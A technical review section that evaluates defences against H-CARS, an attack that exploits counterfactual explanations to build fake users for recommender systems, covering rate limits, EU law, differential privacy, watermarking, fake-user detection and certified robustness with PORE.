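The simplest defence is to explain recommendations only to the person who receives them. H-CARS assumes an interface that explains any user's recommendations, which honest users don't need. This restriction would limit the attacker to explanations for accounts he controls.

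The attacker can still learn a good deal from those accounts, because all users share the same item embeddings. If the site displays ratings publicly, he can also get around the restriction by copying a real customer's visible history to a new account. After the next retraining, the new account's embedding and explanations should be similar to the customer's. They would not be identical, because training starts each embedding from different values and the visible history may be incomplete. Nobody has measured how well a surrogate trained on such copies would work.

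A rate limit on explanations slows the attack. On MovieLens with 80 per cent of the data, H-CARS may have used about 11,000 explanations. An attacker with 47 accounts, each allowed one explanation a day, would need 234 days to collect that many. With 470 accounts, he would need 24 days. He can shorten the delay by opening more accounts, so the limit helps only if opening an account takes money or effort. An honest user would need ten days to get explanations for all ten items on her list, so a real service would probably set a looser limit.

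It is hard to know how low a query limit would have to be. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, copied a classifier that predicts financial distress among borrowers. The copy agreed with the original in 80 per cent of cases after 50 queries with counterfactual explanations, compared with more than 1,000 queries without them. A limit of a few hundred queries would therefore have hindered an attacker who saw only predictions, but done little against one who also saw explanations. A recommender has far more to copy than a yes-or-no classifier, so H-CARS would probably need more than 50 explanations.

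The limit should also count explanations, not requests. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that some services return several counterfactual explanations for one query, to give people a choice, and that each extra one helps the attacker.

Monitoring could catch some of this activity. A new account that asks every day why it received each item on its list is unusual, as is a group of accounts whose histories differ by one item at a time. But an attacker can make each account look ordinary by spreading requests over many of them. Curious customers also request many explanations, so the operator could mistakenly block the people who care about explanations most.

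### What the law requires

Withholding or simplifying explanations would be a poor defence if it were illegal. Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that use recommender systems to set out the main parameters of those systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. In them, the platform must explain why it suggests certain information to a user, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

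A platform can do this with a general description, for example that it recommends films watched by people with similar histories and gives more weight to recent viewing. The article does not mention counterfactual explanations or require a separate explanation for each recommendation. A platform therefore does not seem to breach it by showing explanations only to the account holder, limiting their number or making them less detailed.

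Aïvodji and colleagues describe the General Data Protection Regulation as requiring explanations of the rationale behind automated decisions that significantly affect individuals. Refusing a loan is the standard example. Recommending a film would rarely qualify, though recommending jobs or financial products might. A bank therefore faces a sharper conflict between explanation and security than a streaming service, which offers counterfactual explanations mostly by choice.

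### Adding noise to explanations

An operator can also keep giving explanations but make them less useful for training a surrogate. One way is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what a system releases. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

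With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing a person's record can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. Smaller values give more privacy and usually require more noise.

Ezzeddine and colleagues applied this to explanations from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network learns to produce examples that a second cannot tell from real ones. During training, they limited the size of each example's gradient and added noise before updating the generator, so that it would not reproduce details of individual records. They then copied the classifier using at most 1,000 random inputs. The copy learned to match the original's probabilities as well as its yes-or-no answers, a technique called knowledge distillation.

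With 50 to 200 queries on the borrower data, ordinary explanations gave 82 to 87 per cent agreement and private ones 60 to 75 per cent. The table shows the range of agreement across all query counts, along with prediction gain, which measures how the noise affected the explanations. Prediction gain is the average increase in the model's probability for the desired result when a person follows the explanation.

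| Dataset | Agreement, no explanations | Agreement, private explanations | Prediction gain, ordinary | Prediction gain, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in distress | 57–79% | 60–83% | 0.243 | 0.121 |
| Credit card fraud | 60–81% | 63–82% | 0.700 | 0.445 |
| California house prices | 59–75% | 59–68% | 0.633 | 0.678 |

Private explanations reduced the attacker's success to roughly what it was without explanations. On the housing data, the attacker did worse with private explanations than with none, but this result overstates the protection because the attacker could have ignored them.

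Private explanations were much less useful to honest users on two of the three datasets. Following one raised a borrower's predicted chance half as much as following an ordinary explanation. Ezzeddine and colleagues do not report validity, the share of explanations that actually change the decision, but a change of 12 percentage points will often be too small to do so. The private explanations also fitted the real data no better than the random inputs did. On the borrower data, the error of a network trained to recognise realistic records was 15.6 for random inputs, 8.6 for ordinary explanations and 15.7 for private ones. Ezzeddine and colleagues regard this as a success, since an attacker who submits noise should not receive realistic records in return. They did not test how the private explanations would look to applicants who submit real details.

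The paper reports the noise settings but not the resulting ε, so readers cannot tell how strong the privacy guarantee is. The fraud data contain 492 frauds in 284,807 transactions, and the paper does not mention balancing them. If the test data had the same proportions, a surrogate that labelled every transaction legitimate would agree with any good detector more than 99 per cent of the time, well above the 90 per cent that counts as a successful attack on this dataset. The housing data avoid this problem because they are split at the median price.

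Differential privacy also protects individual records, while a model thief wants the general pattern the records share. In principle, an explanation could reveal nothing about any one customer and still show exactly where the model changes its decision. In these tests, differential privacy protected against copying as a side effect of making the explanations worse.

The method does not carry over easily to recommenders. ACCENT chooses from items already in the user's history, so there are no continuous values to add noise to. Random errors would either leave out an influential film or name a film the user never watched, which she would notice at once. They would also add to ACCENT's existing errors.

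### Giving less detail

A coarser explanation might tell a user that she would not have been recommended the documentary without "two films about the sea". Naming one film out of 1,682 can convey up to 10.7 bits of information, whereas naming one of 20 categories can convey at most 4.3. A surrogate could learn from the category that sea films lead to diving documentaries, a pattern it had probably already learned, but not which films the model relies on most.

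Showing only the category also hides the titles from the user, who needs them to know which entries to delete. An operator could show the category by default, provide the titles on request, and limit the number of requests.

Goethals and colleagues propose k-anonymous explanations as a defence against linkage attacks. Each explanation has to fit at least k people, so a rejected applicant can't recognise the one customer it came from. Grouping numerical values into ranges has a similar purpose. Guo, Choudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations*, note that such a method works against linkage but not against other attacks such as model extraction. One would expect this, because a model's behaviour towards a group of people is still useful to someone who wants to copy it. For a recommender, k-anonymity would mainly protect customers if the operator insisted on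 an interface that explains anyone's recommendations.

### Private retrieval protects the person who asks

Private counterfactual retrieval is meant mainly to hide the applicant's details from the institution, rather than to keep explanations from an attacker. Meel and colleagues consider a rejected applicant who wants to find the accepted customer most like her without telling the bank anything about herself. She might, for instance, have a limited number of attempts to apply and want to improve her chances before using another.

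The bank keeps identical copies of its accepted records on two servers that do not communicate. Suppose the only attribute is a number, which is 3 for the applicant and 7 for a customer, so the squared distance between them is 16. The applicant chooses a random number, here 5, and sends 3 + 5 = 8 to the first server and 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 to the second. Each server subtracts 7 from the number it received and squares the result, which gives 1 and 36. The servers also share a secret number, here 4. To hide the customer's record, the first server adds 4 to its result and the second adds 2 × 4, so they return 5 and 44.

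The applicant subtracts the squares of the amounts she added, 25 and 100, which leaves −20 and −56. Twice the first minus the second is 16, the squared distance she wanted. The secret number also cancels out. In the real scheme, the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, so each server receives a number that is equally likely to be any value and reveals nothing about her. She repeats the comparison for every accepted record, finds the closest and uses a second protocol to fetch it without revealing which record it is.

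The basic version gives her the distance to every accepted record, which reveals a lot about the bank's database. Meel and colleagues therefore add versions that leak less, one of which returns only differences between distances. None of them is designed to prevent someone from copying the bank's model.

Such a scheme would make matters worse for a recommender under attack. The operator already holds the user's history, so the user has little to hide from it, while an attacker could send queries that the operator cannot see and therefore cannot monitor.

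### Marking explanations to trace a copy

Guo and colleagues accept that someone may copy the model, so they try to make the copy recognisable. Their method, CFMark, makes a tiny change to each counterfactual explanation before the service releases it. A copy trained on the changed explanations should become slightly more confident about them than about the originals, and the owner can test for this later.

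For an explanation c, CFMark looks for a watermark m that makes the following quantity as large as possible, with no feature changing by more than a set limit:

$$\lambda_1 \log\frac{f_1(c+m)}{f_1(c)} \;-\; \lambda_2\, D_{KL}\big(F(c+m)\,\|\,F(c)\big) \;-\; \lambda_3 \log\frac{f_2(c+m)}{f_2(c)}$$

F is the owner's model. The owner also trains two models to stand in for other people's, f₁ on watermarked explanations and f₂ without any. The first term rewards a watermark that makes f₁ more confident. The second keeps F's prediction nearly the same, so that the explanation remains valid. The third penalises a watermark that also makes f₂ more confident, because the test would then wrongly flag models that had not used explanations. Without this term, the test flagged 48 of 50 such models on credit data. It flagged two when the term had a weight of 0.5 and none when the weight was 1.

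To test a suspect model, the owner submits n pairs of explanations, one of each pair with the watermark and one without, and records the difference d in the model's confidence. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference exceeds a chosen minimum τ by more than chance would explain:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \tau}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. If τ is zero and 100 pairs have an average difference of 0.03 and an s_d of 0.1, then t is 3. A value above about 1.66 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so the owner would conclude that the suspect had trained on the explanations.

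Guo and colleagues ran the test on 1,800 models extracted with three attacks, using four datasets and three ways of generating explanations. The average F1 score was 0.89. The watermark reduced validity by an average of 1.3 per cent and increased the distance between a person's data and the explanation by 1.6 per cent, so it degraded the explanations much less than making them private did. Training the copied models further did not remove the watermark. The test still detected more than three quarters of the copies after 60 per cent of their connections were deleted.

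A test that flagged every model would have had an F1 score of 0.80, though, because two of the three attacks used explanations and so two thirds of the models should have been flagged. The method's scores for individual combinations ranged from 0.52 to 1.00. The lowest, well below this baseline, came from credit data with explanations from a variational autoencoder. The scores for DiCE, between 0.93 and 0.98, are strong evidence that the method can work.

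Against H-CARS, the main difficulty is that the owner needs the suspect model's output probabilities. A company that copies a competitor's model to sell predictions has to give customers access to the copy, so the owner can pose as a customer and test it. But an H-CARS attacker runs his surrogate on his own computer and releases only fake users, so no one has a reason or an opportunity to test the surrogate.

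The watermark would also need a new form, because a film is either in an explanation or not. When a recommendation has several valid explanations, the operator could use a secret rule to choose among them without making any of them less accurate. The resulting pattern might not survive the training of the surrogate and the search for fake histories, but if it did, the operator could look for it in the histories of new accounts without seeing the surrogate.

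### Finding the fake users

Fake users have to appear on the real service, so the operator has a better chance to intervene. Wang and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on defences for recommenders and divided the defences into methods that filter the training data and methods that make training more robust. The filters include classifiers trained on known fake users, clustering methods for finding unusual groups, and methods that estimate how trustworthy each record is.

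A classifier needs examples of fake users to learn from, and an operator rarely has many confirmed ones. Wrongly flagging real users is also a serious problem when fakes are rare. Suppose 47 of 990 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the 943 real users. It would flag about 42 fake accounts and 47 real ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts would belong to real users. Deleting those users' data would make their recommendations worse and could slightly change everyone else's.

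H-CARS does little to disguise its fake users. If each of them watches all five target films, the operator can search for groups of accounts that share the same few obscure films. If 1 per cent of users had watched each film and people chose films independently, only one real user in ten billion would have watched all five. Real tastes are related, so the overlap would be more common than that, but 47 such accounts among a thousand users would still be very unusual. An attacker could respond by giving each fake user only one target, which would leave about nine accounts to promote each film.

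Attackers can usually adapt in this way. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, point out that detectors assume a statistical difference between fake and real users, and that an attacker who knows which difference a detector looks for can design fake users without it. Poisoned data can also escape detection without being designed to. Artelt and colleagues, whose made-up loan applicants made explanations harder to act on, found that existing defence methods failed to detect these applicants. The poisoned points lie close to the decision threshold, where many real applicants probably lie too, which may be why they do not stand out.

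Newer methods reduce the influence of suspicious users instead of deleting them. *Robust Recommendation against Shilling Attacks via List Consistency and Counterfactual Neighbor Analysis*, a 2026 conference paper by Mo, Chen and colleagues, presents one called ConsisRec. It takes each user's 40 highest-ranked items from an existing recommender and builds a network that links users to those items. It then calculates new embeddings from this network and picks the final 20 recommendations.

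To find suspicious users, ConsisRec hides a random 30 per cent of the links, recalculates the embeddings and measures how far each user's has moved. It does this three times and takes the average:

$$\Delta_u = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3} \left\| e_u - e_{u,s} \right\|$$

The embedding e_u uses all the links, and e_{u,s} uses those left after the sth round of hiding. Mo and colleagues expect a real user's embedding to be stable, because her recommendations support one another, and a fake user's to move more. A running average of Δ_u becomes the user's risk score r_u, and the user's influence on her neighbours in the network has the weight

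$$\gamma_u = 1 - \sigma(\beta r_u)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function and β sets how strongly risk counts. The same calculation gives every item a weight. Mo and colleagues describe a weight of 1 as full trust, but the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so even a user with no risk at all gets a weight of only 0.5. With their setting of β = 0.7, a risk score of 1 reduces it to 0.33.

They tested ConsisRec on MovieLens-1M with 1 per cent fake users, each of whom watched the target films and other films chosen at random. Recall is the share of a user's held-out films that appear in her top 20. The original recommender's recall was 0.2563 without the attack and 0.2545 with it. With ConsisRec added, recall under attack was 0.2617. ConsisRec raised recall about four times as much as the attack had lowered it, so most of the gain must come from better recommendations in general.

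That makes it attractive to an operator, who would not have to give up accuracy for safety. But Mo and colleagues did not measure how many people received a target item. They leave that for later work, along with stronger attacks and other datasets. A random attack is also the easiest to resist. An optimised fake user whose films fit together well might have a fairly stable embedding, while an honest user with varied tastes might not. The honest user would then lose some influence on other people's recommendations without knowing it.

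The counterfactual analysis in ConsisRec works out what an embedding would be if some links were missing. The operator can do this privately, and it doesn't produce explanations for users, so an attacker can't collect anything from it.

### Training on deliberately damaged data

Adversarial training prepares a model for bad data by showing it bad data during training. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra (2024), in *Robust Explainable Recommendation*, used it to protect explanations, after their earlier tests had shown how easily these deteriorate. They trained recommenders whose explanations name features of the item, using the combined loss

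$$L_{total} = (1-\lambda)\,L(X, Y) + \lambda\,L(X, Y + \Delta Y)$$

In this formula, X records how often each user mentions each feature in reviews. Y, which stands for the interaction matrix elsewhere, here records how reviewers describe each item. ΔY moves every entry of Y by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss most. The model therefore learns to recommend and explain well even when the descriptions are somewhat wrong, and λ sets the weight of this goal relative to performance on the original data.

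They tested the method on two of the recommenders from their earlier work, CER and EFM, using reviews of restaurants and other businesses, music and e-books. They report better explanations overall, both under normal conditions and under worst-case changes to the trained models' parameters. An attacker with fake accounts could change Y by writing fake reviews, and the training method seems better suited to that threat than to the parameter changes they tested. It would not necessarily stop an attacker from promoting an item by adding interactions, and a model with more reliable explanations could even be a better source of training data for a surrogate.

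This defence adds at least one gradient calculation to each training step, and it reduces accuracy somewhat if λ or the size of the change is too large. Rewording explanations written by language models has an equally narrow purpose, since it makes the explanations less persuasive without changing what the system recommends.

### A limit on what any group of fake users can do

The defences so far depend on how the attacker behaves, so he can try to evade them by behaving differently. PORE, a method from Jia and colleagues, provides a mathematical guarantee that depends only on the number of fake users. Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all the real ratings, the algorithm and its parameters, and that each fake user can rate any number of items. Explanations cannot weaken the guarantee, because the attacker already has all the information they could reveal.

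PORE draws many random samples of users and trains a separate recommender on each. Each recommender recommends one item to every user in its sample, which counts as a vote for that item, and a user's final list contains the ten items with the most votes. A fake user can influence only the recommenders whose samples include it.

Suppose there are ten real users and PORE trains a recommender on every possible pair, so each user belongs to nine pairs. For one user, seven of her nine recommenders vote for film X and two for film Y. If an attacker adds a fake user, only one new pair includes her. Her original nine recommenders are not trained on the fake user's data, so their votes stay the same. Whatever ratings the attacker chooses, Y gains at most one vote, and X still wins by at least seven to three.

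With n real users, e fake ones and samples of s users, the number of new votes that the attacker might control, as a share of all the possible samples of real users, is

$$v = \frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}} - \frac{s}{n}$$

In the example, v is 1/45, one new vote against the 45 possible pairs of real users. PORE assumes the worst about these votes and works out how many items must survive. Formally, for a set of items I_u, such as the original top-ten list of user u, it finds a number r for which

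$$\min_{Y'} \left| I_u \cap T_u(Y, Y') \right| \ge r$$

T_u is the user's list after training on the real interactions Y and the fake ones Y′. The minimum covers every possible choice of up to e fake users. The value of r varies between users, depending on how clearly their votes favour certain items.

There are too many possible samples of 200 from 943 users to draw them all, so Jia and colleagues drew 100,000 and bounded the error statistically. The probability that the calculated r is wrong for even one user is at most 0.1 per cent. PORE was about as accurate as a single recommender of the same type in a test on MovieLens-100K with samples of 300 users and no attack: 33.3 per cent of its recommendations were films that users had rated in the held-out data, compared with 33.1 per cent for the single recommender.

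PORE's guarantee covers only small attacks. To push a film off a list of ten, the attacker has to get ten others above it, so he must divide his votes among them. Even a film that had received all of a user's votes is safe only while there are fewer than ten times as many new votes as old ones. With samples of 200 on MovieLens-100K, the formula for v limits the guarantee to ten fake users. The largest H-CARS test on this data used 47, and with that many, only about one sample in 50,000 would contain no fake users.

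Samples of 50 would raise the limit to roughly 45 fake users. Jia and colleagues note that small samples make the system more robust but less accurate, because each recommender learns from fewer people. Their analysis allows a single fake user to rate all 1,682 films, and they suggest that a stronger guarantee might be possible if the operator limited how many items each account could rate.

A more important gap for H-CARS is that PORE protects the items already on the list but does not directly keep others off it. The guarantee excludes the target item only if all ten of a user's recommendations are certain to survive. If only nine are, the target could still take the tenth place. Jia and colleagues leave to future work a limit on how many people receive a target item.

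Training 100,000 recommenders also takes a lot of computation, although they can be trained in parallel and each uses little data. Far fewer are enough for good recommendations, but the guarantee is then weaker because the statistical bounds are wider. On MovieLens-10M, Jia and colleagues used 1,000. PORE would also make counterfactual explanations harder to produce, since ACCENT estimates influence from the gradients of one trained model, while PORE's list comes from a vote among thousands. An operator who adopted PORE would need another way to explain recommendations.

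The table lists the defences in the order of the steps they affect.

| Defence | Link it breaks | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations for one's own account only | Learning from real users' explanations | No test; copied histories may get around it | Almost none for honest users |
| Rate limits and monitoring | Collecting enough explanations | Copying a classifier to 80% agreement took only 50 queries with explanations | Delays, and wrongly blocked users |
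| Differentially private explanations | Training the surrogate | Agreement fell from 82–87% to 60–75% on borrower data with 50–200 queries | Half the prediction gain on the same data |
| Coarser or k-anonymous explanations | Training the surrogate; identifying customers | No test against poisoning | Users cannot see exactly which entries to delete |
| Private counterfactual retrieval | None; it protects the person who asks | Proof that each server learns nothing about her | Extra servers; the operator cannot monitor queries |
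| CFMark | Keeping a copied model undetected | F1 of 0.52 to 1.00 on classifiers; needs access to the copy | 1–2% lower explanation quality |
| Fake-user detection | Getting fake users into the training data | ConsisRec improved recall under a random attack; target exposure not measured | Honest users lose influence or their data |
| Adversarial training | Damage to explanations | Better explanations after changes to model parameters; no test with fake users | Longer training and possibly lower accuracy |
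| PORE | Effect of fake users on retraining | Proof, for at most ten fake users with samples of 200 on MovieLens-100K | Up to 100,000 recommenders to train |
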